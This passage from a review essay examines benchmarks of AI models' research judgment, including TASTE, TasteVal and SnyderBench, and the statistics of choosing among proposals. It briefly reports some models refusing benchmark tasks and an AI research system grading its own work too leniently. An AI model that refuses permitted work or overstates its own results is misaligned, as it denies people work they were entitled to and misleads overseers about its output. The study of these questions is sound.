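The order of the models in the table means very little. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on tests of agents' work, yet they scored near 50%, below Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. The order also changes with the wording of the question. In the main test, models predict what a particular researcher decided. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgment instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%. Haiku 4.5 also reached 62%, but it lost much of that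 lead when they removed the pairs containing the four most common proposals.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, a net gain of eleven pairs. When it scored proposals one at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. However, both results come from the same 92 pairs, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Fable 5 also refused some queries, and Baig and colleagues replaced the missing answers with its answers to variants of the same query or, if there were none, with Opus 4.8's answers.

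Better evidence comes from the 74 pairs of proposals that answer different questions. When shown the questions, Fable 5 judged 69% of these pairs correctly and Kimi K3 66%. Fable 5's result is more than three standard errors above chance, which is hard to explain by luck even after allowing for the number of models tested. The best models of mid-2026 probably had some ability to judge safety proposals, and the overall score probably understated it.

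It is less certain how far the models trailed the researchers. The gap on the full set is 17 points. Without the four most common proposals, 52 pairs remain, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and the outside researchers about 70%. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 7 points, nearly as large as the remaining gap of about 8 points.

Bad labels do not explain the low scores. On the 63 pairs where most outside researchers agreed with the label, Fable 5 was right 64% of the time and Kimi K3 57%.

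The researchers' instructions made a surprisingly large difference. Without them, Fable 5 scored 46%, so being told what to look for helped about as much as the extra reasoning. Most other models also scored higher with the instructions. The invented team asked for a ranking without saying what standard to use, and it should have written one down.

Examples helped less reliably. Baig and colleagues also gave the models other proposals along with the researchers' scores and comments. Together with the instructions, the examples raised Kimi K3 to 66% but lowered Opus 5 to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for shortcuts. One model noted that a researcher usually gave 3s and marked down projects that relied heavily on synthetic data, then predicted the next score from that. This may describe the researcher accurately, but it is weak evidence of the project's quality.

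### Favoring the proposal that answers the question

The models did worst on the 18 pairs of proposals that answer the same question. The table gives results for the five models Baig and colleagues examined most closely.

| Model | Different questions, shown | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 33% | 44% |
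| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 28% | 50% |

Guessing would get about half of these pairs right, so scores near 30% mean that the models tended to favor the proposals the researchers liked less.

The likely cause is that the models judged how well each proposal answered the question. They read the same instruction as the researchers, to treat every proposal as an adequate answer, but apparently did not follow it. Each model explained its choice in about 100 words, and Fable 5 classified the explanations. How well a proposal answered the question drove 42% of the choices between answers to the same question and 5% of the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the five models' average rose by 17 points on pairs from the same question and did not change on pairs from different questions.

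The better answer is often the worse proposal, possibly because the proposal that follows a question most literally is also the most obvious thing to do. The researcher who disliked the jailbreak proposal complained that it merely did what the question asked for.

Hiding the question raised the five models' average score to 47%, which is still no better than guessing. Nearly all the models scored lower when they could see the question, but the size of the effect is uncertain because, with only 18 pairs, a single model's score has a standard error of about 12 points.

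Pairs like these come closest to how people use an advisor. A researcher asks one question, gets several proposals and wants to know which is best. Starting a new conversation and leaving out the original question is an easy precaution, but it has a drawback if the researcher wants that question answered. The study's instructions treated whether the proposals answered the question as settled, and in ordinary use it often isn't.

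### Order, importance and novelty

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' judgments. Qwen3.7-Max was the most sensitive, with its probabilities moving by 25 points on average. Much of this was inconsistency, since its probabilities moved by 16 points even when the same pair was repeated in the same order. Fable 5's probabilities moved by about 4 points in both cases. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), but with 19 models and such noisy scores, this is only suggestive.

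TASTE averages over both orders of the proposals. A researcher who asks once gets an answer for only one order, but asking again with the proposals reversed takes just a minute. If the answer changes, the first one was little evidence of which proposal is stronger.

Baig and colleagues also had five models compare the proposals in each pair on importance, tractability and novelty, and measured how closely each rating correlated with the model's own preference and with the researchers' labels. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

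| The model's rating of | Correlation with its own preference | Correlation with researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly preferred the proposal they rated as more important, but their importance ratings were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. The two models that scored highest overall, Fable 5 and Kimi K3, also had the importance ratings that best matched those choices. Judging importance requires a view about which risks will matter and what a result would change, and a proposal can claim in one sentence that its risk matters and that its result would make a difference.

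Novelty shows the opposite pattern. The models could apparently recognize which proposals researchers would favor for their novelty, but gave novelty almost no weight when choosing. That part of the gap might be easy to close by telling a model to value novelty more. This might not improve its advice, however, because the AI ideas that reviewers found novel in the study by Si and colleagues lost most of their appeal once somebody tried them.

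The negative figures for tractability mean that both models and researchers tended to prefer the projects that the models considered harder to finish.

### Objections and replies

Readers on LessWrong raised three objections when the benchmark came out. In reply to one reader, one of the benchmark's creators confirmed that the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to discuss their judgments, and that they agreed more often than chance only after doing so. The creator argued that every model tested can reason before answering, and that a capable model should make better use of that reasoning than it would by following a script that told it to imitate a conversation. But the creator accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The reader wanted the published conclusion changed, and wondered whether the main thing missing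 was debate among several copies of a model.

The paper also reports figures for ratings that researchers made alone. When the rules for confidence and score gaps are applied to these ratings, agreement is 59% for proposals that answer different questions and 46% for proposals that answer the same one. These figures don't come from the 92 benchmark pairs, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 60%. Still, the researchers' advantage in this test depends heavily on having talked to someone. Researchers often ask a model for advice as a substitute for that conversation, so the relevant comparison may be with one person reading alone.

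Another reader thought the test limited both the researchers and Fable 5 too much. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. This objection has some support, because Fable 5 improved with extra reasoning and nearly a tenth of the listed disagreements came from not knowing earlier work. A model with a search tool might find that work faster than a person. But more time might help the researchers just as much, so loosening these limits would not necessarily narrow the gap.

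The third objection was that Anthropic could train its models towards a benchmark of research taste, and a model with better taste could speed up work on making AI more capable as well as safer. The creator replied that companies will build benchmarks for research with measurable results anyway, and that it is uncertain how far the resulting skill will carry over to research that people must judge. The creator also argued that if training towards one hard-to-verify benchmark improved judgment in general, models would probably be much stronger already. The creator conceded that a large collection of such benchmarks could help companies find training methods that do generalize, but expected safety researchers to use the benchmarking method more than anyone else.

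In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that the safety community should build more benchmarks of this sort if it wants safety research to improve as quickly as capabilities research, which AI companies already measure and automate.

TASTE seems too small to do much good or harm as a training target. Baig and colleagues suggest using it to check methods for improving a model's judgment, but a method that raised a model from 60% to 65% would change fewer than five verdicts, too few to distinguish from luck. The procedure for getting researchers to agree is probably more useful than TASTE itself, and anyone can copy it for capabilities research too.

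### Agreement with ten people is not correctness

The score measures how well a model agrees with a few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, a second supplied 27 and a third 14. Four of the ten researchers supplied none, because they never felt strongly confident that the difference between proposals was large enough. Outside researchers checked the labels, but the original ten all came from two neighboring organizations and sometimes judged proposals outside their specialties. If people in that community share a mistaken view of which problems matter, a model that avoided the mistake would lose points.

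The proposals also limit what the test can measure. All 50 came from one model. The researchers who labeled them rated 25 at 1 or 2 out of 5 and only eight at 4 or 5, so most comparisons are between weak and middling proposals or between middling and good ones. The scaffold's instructions excluded most interpretability research and work on collusion between AI systems, and every project had to fit a short fellowship. A high score would be weak evidence that a model could have advised Anthropic's interpretability team on its change of direction.

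The newest model in the study is Opus 5, from July 2026, and no TASTE scores have turned up for any model released after August. Models have since improved a good deal on work that can be checked. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 was better than the best human experts tested at designing experiments for a problem someone else has chosen.

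Judgment appears to be improving more slowly. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that test it. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

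## Can models predict which idea will work, and what is an imperfect prediction worth?

Comparing a model's predictions with the results of ideas that have already been tested is a stricter test than checking whether it agrees with researchers. Nearly all tests of this kind come from ordinary machine learning, where success means raising a benchmark score.

### Which of two methods scores higher?

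Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and asked which method would win on more benchmarks. In one example, both methods are ways of jailbreaking a model.

Wen and colleagues took methods and results from conference papers. They compared two methods only if the same paper had tested both, because settings often differ between papers. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes an idea published after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

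The system's search agent first finds earlier papers related to either idea, summarizes them in full and discards the irrelevant ones. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 older pairs then reads the summaries and predicts which idea will work better. It was right 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% with the same search results, and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same.

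Wen and colleagues understate the untuned models' performance when they call 52% no better than guessing. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its answer counted as correct only if it picked the right idea both times. Flipping a coin for each answer would therefore score only 25%.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 difficult pairs on five topics, including alignment. Five researchers judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so luck could explain much of the system's lead. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 60%.

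Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas, which rules out leaked answers. They took 35 of the prompting ideas that Si and colleagues had paid researchers to carry out, and paired each with the standard method it was meant to beat. Excluding ties, the system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

The system may also have relied partly on surface features. Wen and colleagues checked 289 possible shortcuts proposed by a language model, such as favoring the more specialized idea. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one. The shortcuts explain some of the system's success, but far from all of it.

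### A small model trained on leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) showed that the task doesn't need a large model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks, with each pair tied to a single benchmark, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used the same strict scoring, so random guessing again gets 25%.

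| Model | Language tasks (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned, with reasoning | 25% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to give only the answer | 77% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason before answering | 71% | 49% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning effort | 61% | 46% |

The small model easily beats GPT-5 on language tasks, but its lead almost disappears in other fields, such as speech synthesis. The language test is easier for a trained model because its ideas come from the same leaderboards and years as the training data, while the other test uses only results from 2024 onwards. On the pairs that Wen's team built, the best of the small models scored 67%, compared with 77% for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

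Mule and colleagues wanted the model to give useful reasons as well as answers. One version stopped giving reasons during training, and when they penalized short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each answer. Another often justified its choice by calling one idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A third gave coherent reasons, but they say they have not yet shown that such a model helps anyone choose from a list of ideas.

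### Newer models and past experiments

Without fine-tuning, general-purpose models can now predict with some accuracy which of two candidates will do better. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models were 61.5% accurate on 18,438 comparisons between machine-learning solutions when they also read a checked report on the data. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the better of two candidates 65% to 67% of the time, with near-ties excluded. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show how fast models are improving.

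*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well some of the newest models could predict the effect of 269 changes to a program on its score across eight small tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results. Its performance was uneven, with figures of 94% on classifying toxic comments and 39% on identifying dog breeds. The test may be easier than real research because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, which spreads out the outcomes.

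Records of past experiments can improve predictions more than a better model can. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to rank experiments by expected gain. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true ranking, which rose to 0.77 when the model could read the results of earlier experiments in the same setting. In one setting they compared 13 models, and the weakest model with these records outperformed the strongest without them. Alignment research has few such records. One of the closest examples is the log of methods that agents tried in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

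An advisor that starts well may also get worse as a project advances. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, had three models judge pairs of proposed changes from the logs of automated research runs. Their verdicts were right 83% of the time at the start of a run, but only 57% of the time once three or more changes had succeeded. The models gave verdicts more often even as their accuracy fell. Showing them only the most similar past attempts and their outcomes restored accuracy to 84%.

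### Predicting citations

Most safety projects don't end in a benchmark score, but nearly every published paper collects citations. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how quickly a paper will collect them. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, ranked by how fast they gained citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared short descriptions of the papers' ideas in pairs. All three did badly, even when told that only citations mattered.

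The creators concluded that these models do not have superhuman research taste, but they did not call it worse than human, because no people took the test. They also doubted their measure, because a paper may gain citations when its authors are famous or had more computing power, and because the sample contains only published successes.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to pick the paper in each pair with more citations. Their best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4. It did as well on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ends. Training also helped when both papers were linked to the same faculty member, so the model learned more than how to recognize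 famous names.

The two results are compatible. Tong and colleagues chose pairs with a large difference in citations, while *TastyBench* ranks papers on one narrow topic, all with at least 20 citations, and some of them must be nearly tied. Tong's models also read the abstracts, which may mention results. The descriptions in *TastyBench* had the results removed, which is closer to the situation of an advisor comparing plans that have no results yet.

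Even perfect citation forecasts would be a poor guide to a project's value for safety. A citation from a team that makes models more capable counts the same as one from a team that makes them safer. *TastyBench* gives speeding up AI progress as an example of what makes a project good, but some safety researchers would consider that a harm. Popular topics have more people available to cite each paper, so an advisor that maximized citations would tend to send researchers where many already work. If the invented team showed that its detector fails on stronger models, and a company then dropped its plan to rely on such a detector, the result could prevent a serious mistake and still get few citations. Some useful safety work is never shared outside the company that did it, so it gets no citations.

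### What a 60% judge is worth

A judge that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time may sound nearly useless. But a team with ten proposals and time for one cares about how good the chosen proposal turns out to be, and simple mathematics gives a rough idea. The calculation below is an illustration and rests on three assumptions:

- each proposal has a true quality that a single number can express;
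- true quality and the judge's score are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve, and their correlation is r;
- the ten proposals are independent of one another, and the team picks the one with the highest score.

Take any two proposals. The difference in their scores also has correlation r with the difference in their true quality, and the judge is right when both differences have the same sign. For normal variables, the probability of this is

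pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Solving for r gives r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). The best of ten independent proposals is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The proposal with the highest score is on average r × 1.54 standard deviations above it.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Average true quality of the top-scored proposal, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
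| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 |

The 60% is the best model's score on Anthropic's TASTE, and the 77% is the outside researchers' score. A proposal 0.48 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 68% of all proposals, and one at 1.15 is better than about 88%. A judge as accurate as the model provides nearly a third of the possible benefit with a few queries, and one as accurate as the researchers provides three quarters.

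Foster and colleagues measured the benefit directly. At each step, their agent wrote 15 candidate changes to a machine-learning program, a mid-sized open model chose one, and the agent ran only that one. After 24 hours, the average score on 20 tasks was 0.711, compared with 0.684 when the agent chose at random. Choosing the candidate that did best in validation at every step would have given 0.748, so the model's choices achieved about 42% of the possible gain. With the model's help, the agent reached the random agent's final score in about 15 hours. Still, a run with the model's help beat a run without it only 59% of the time.

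Small trials helped further. When the judge could spend five minutes testing cut-down versions of two candidates, its accuracy rose to 79%. Trials at every step of the full runs raised the final score to 0.729, or 70% of the possible gain. The invented team could do something similar by using a model to cut ten proposals to three and then spending a few days on each. This works only if a few days' results help predict how the full project will turn out, which is doubtful when the project concerns models that don't exist yet.

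### Why test scores don't transfer directly

The figures in the table assume that the test pairs are a random sample of the proposals a team has to choose between, but TASTE kept only pairs with a wide gap in scores. Such pairs are easier to judge, so the same accuracy implies a weaker judge. If, again as an illustration, the two proposals in every pair were two standard deviations apart in true quality, 60% accuracy would imply an r of only 0.18, and 77% would imply 0.46. The top-scored of ten proposals would then be 0.27 and 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, respectively, a little over half of the earlier figures.

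A judge that does well across many questions can also be bad at comparing answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge that scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole set, but much of this came from differences between prompts. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.27, and a user who chose the answer the judge scored highest would get only 21% of the possible gain. On TASTE, the best models scored well below 50% on the few pairs that share a question, when they could see the question. If that held in general, the top-scored proposal would be worse than average.

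Other problems could make the estimate too high or too low. Errors in the TASTE labels lower measured accuracy, so a model's judgments could correlate with true quality more strongly than its score implies, or less strongly if the researchers share a bias. Ten proposals from one model may also resemble one another, which leaves less to gain from choosing well. If a few projects produce most of a field's value, a bell curve describes quality badly, and the judge's ability to recognize those few projects matters most. The formula also doesn't apply to the strictly scored accuracies in the studies by Wen's and Mule's teams, because guessing gets 25% under that scoring.

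### Why the top-ranked idea is usually overrated

A proposal can score high because it is good or because the judge overrated it. The top-ranked proposal usually scored high for both reasons, so its true quality tends to fall short of its score. This happens even if the judge is unbiased and overrates as many proposals as it underrates.

In an auction, for example, each bidder estimates what the prize is worth, and the most optimistic one wins. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

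The effect grows as the list gets longer, because there are more chances for a large error. The next table uses the same assumptions as before, plus the assumption that the judge's scores have the same mean and spread as true quality. Figures are in standard deviations above the mean.

| Number of proposals | Top score | True quality, 60% judge | True quality, 77% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
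| 100 | 2.51 | 0.78 | 1.88 |

With the 60% judge, going from 10 proposals to 100 raises the top-scoring proposal's score by almost one standard deviation but its true quality by only 0.3. The gap between score and quality widens from 1.1 to 1.7. With the better judge, it widens from 0.4 to 0.6.

The results of Bansal and colleagues fit this pattern, even though their models looked cautious. All five underestimated the changes that turned out to have large effects. But an agent choosing what to run doesn't yet know the effects, so it has to start from the predictions. Calculating backwards from the published figures gives an average actual gain of about 0.8 points when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 point, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other four models. The ideas these models favored most therefore gained somewhat less than predicted on average.

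Selection can even make a harmful idea look good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a program one unit worse, with a typical measurement error of one unit. An agent that keeps only changes it measures as improvements will reject this one about five times in six. When it keeps the change, the measured gain averages about half a unit, although the true effect is a loss of one.

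Proposals that are harder to judge may also be overrepresented at the top of a ranking. *Decision System Engineering* points out that when everyone must pass the same high bar, too many members of a group with noisier scores get through, and those who do are worse on average. Plans about future AI systems are probably harder to score than small experiments on present models. If so, some could rank highly mainly because the judge makes larger errors about them.

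A team can correct for some of this by pulling every score towards the average, and pulling harder when the judge is less reliable. If all proposals are equally hard to judge, this leaves the ranking unchanged but gives a more realistic estimate of what the winner will deliver. If some are harder to judge than others, the correction can also change the ranking, because it lowers a high score more when that score is less certain. The team can also ask a different judge to score the winner without seeing the first score. The second score won't contain the random error that put the proposal on top, but it will repeat any mistake the two judges share, which is a real risk if both are language models trained on similar text.

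## Can models choose a good question as well as a good experiment?

A model that predicts results well can still choose a question that doesn't matter. "Research taste" covers choosing both questions and experiments. The invented team chooses a question when it decides whether to build a detector or to measure how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Once it has settled on the detector, it chooses experiments by deciding which activations to read, which training examples to collect, and what result would count as failure. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that the best models have become good at choosing experiments but lag at choosing questions, while a third seems to suggest the opposite.

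### Experiments for a problem that someone else has set

TasteVal, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts tested, tests only how well models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn, who built it, keep its eight tasks secret so that future models can't train on them. In one example task that didn't make the final set, the goal is to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts clean web text as well as possible.

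The tested model, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model, so differences in programming skill can't explain the results. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

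Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two of them attempted each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach the same score

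The comparison uses the final score of whichever run did worse and counts that run as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert reaches the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A model's overall multiplier is a geometric mean over its runs and then over the tasks.

Across 20 models, the multiplier ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results differ enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its multiplier. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because it sets the best of about three experts against an average of six runs. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

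### Why only one measure shows a sharp acceleration

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn also report a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of time, on a scale where a trivial solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change of pace.

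The likely reason is that progress slows during a run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert reaches 30% of the final score after one hour, 60% after two and 90% after ten, then needs another 30 hours for the last 10%. A model that improves on its predecessor's finish of 30% by reaching 60% doubles both performance and the compute multiplier. Improving from 90% to 100% raises performance by only a ninth but quadruples the compute multiplier, from 0.25 to 1. Steady gains in score can therefore look like a sudden acceleration once models approach the expert's level.

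The faster figure matters most to a company that is waiting for chips to run its experiments, while the slower figure is more useful to a team that wants the best result from a fixed budget.

The choice of measure strongly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing model of AI progress, the probability that better research taste alone would make progress keep speeding up rose from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that models improve at choosing problems as quickly as they improve at designing experiments, and TasteVal provides no evidence for that.

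### Taste or optimization?

Raising a given score may seem more like optimization than taste, and TasteVal's data partly support this objection. A language model classified 540 of the final submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. None contained a part that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

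But the experts didn't invent anything either. By the same classification, 20% of their submissions were tuned recipes, 72% combined known parts, and 8% substantially changed a known part. The lack of invention may therefore reflect the tasks, which have quick scoring and short deadlines, more than the models. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that progress so far has come from "shallow and moderate optimization" and may slow if further gains require new ideas. Still, deciding what to try next is part of a researcher's judgment, so "experimental taste" is a fair name for the skill, provided the word "experimental" stays.

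The run records show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, a weakness that could matter more in research without a score. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later discarded any single improvement smaller than that. Claude also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

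Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and the scores from the models on four tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The experts could see the scores, so the lower figures understate how well the models compare with people. The models built their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

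A team led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton tested an AI system on problems that had no official score. The system ran on Opus 4.8, which had come close to the expert baseline on TasteVal with a multiplier of 0.84. The team gave it the research questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network, so both are close to alignment research.

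The system ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature competently, but the papers' original authors gave its work 2 out of 6 on one task and 1 out of 6 on the other. It settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. Its reviews of its own work were too lenient, and it kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused.

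Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may judge work harshly when it departs from their own. Some researchers thought a scaffold with tighter constraints would fix part of the problem. But people had supplied the question in both cases, so a poor choice of question can't explain the low marks. Skill at experiments seems to depend heavily on having a reliable measure of progress. Owen (2026) also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from the InnovationEval benchmark.

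### Strong designs, weaker questions

SnyderBench, a test from political science, measures both skills in the same proposals. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question about cause and effect with a design that could answer it. The models received summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisors, as examples of good taste. Each model did the task 15 times, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals.

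PhD candidates and AI models then graded the proposals blind, each time comparing a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers. They chose which design would more convincingly answer its own question and which proposal would teach more about an important question or mechanism in American politics, assuming that nobody knew the answers yet.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the frontier models released since January 2026 have beaten his more than half the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, events such as very close elections that separate people or places into comparable groups without a researcher's help. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. But only Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder at choosing questions,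 and no OpenAI model won more than half of those comparisons.

The design comparison gives the models two advantages. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since become stricter about evidence of cause and effect. His studies also had to work with data that existed, while nobody has carried out the models' proposals. The AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested also looked strong on paper, but they looked weaker after researchers tried them.

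The two results may also be connected. Clean natural experiments are rare, and many answer only narrow questions. A model free to pick its own question can pick one because a clean design is available, which would raise its score for design and lower its score for the question.

The finding about questions is less certain than the one about designs, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question means much in such a loosely defined field, or whether people value a question partly because a person chose it. If all the graders had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the time, so scores well below half imply some shared preference. That preference could be a weak one among the human graders, or it could come from the AI graders, whose judgment of importance is in doubt. On TASTE,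 the models' ratings of importance were only weakly related to what safety researchers preferred.

A larger experiment suggests the same thing, though it measured novelty, not importance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research that was less novel than human work and still needed human guidance.

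### Finding the topic but missing the problem

IdeaTaste compares proposals written from the literature up to 2025 with what the same fields published in 2026, so it doesn't depend on graders' opinions of a question. A language model summarizes each document under five headings, including the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Under each heading, a second model checks whether a 2026 paper has a counterpart among the proposals. Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another to see how much overlap to expect.

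The table shows the share of 2026 papers with a counterpart in automated research, in which AI systems do parts of scientific work. The two models each wrote 300 proposals on assigned topics.

| Part of the idea | Among other 2026 papers | Among Llama 4 Scout's proposals | Among DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
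| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The models made fewer proposals than the 1,136 papers the field published, so they had fewer chances to match. But when Zhong and colleagues had two models generate more proposals, up to the number of papers, the matches leveled off well below the human figure in all four fields.

The models did much better at a coarser level. Zhong and colleagues labeled each document with a task and a method. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents were assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals, they covered nearly all of the field's tasks and methods, weighted by how common they were. But they covered only about half of the task-method combinations.

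One of their examples concerns large models that use only a few of their many components, called experts, for each piece of text. Loading the right experts into memory causes delays. A 2026 paper describes retraining the part of the model that selects experts to favor recently used ones. One AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding a system to predict which experts it would need next. In another proposal, the same AI came up with the paper's approach.

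Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is working out a concrete approach, not finding something to work on. That seems to contradict SnyderBench, but the study's figures support a narrower conclusion. Human papers also match one another far less often on approach than on problem, so some of the drop in the models' matches isn't a weakness of the models. Llama 4 Scout stays at roughly a third of the human level under most headings. Both models also miss most of the specific problems that researchers took up. They find a field's topics easily but have much more trouble choosing a question within a topic, so they fall short well before they reach the approach.

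The two studies also define success differently. SnyderBench graders judged whether a design would convincingly answer its question, while IdeaTaste checks whether any researcher pursued a similar approach. A sound design that nobody used would win in SnyderBench but get no credit in IdeaTaste. IdeaTaste also tested mostly small and mid-range models, while SnyderBench included the strongest models.

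### What a field did next and what it should do

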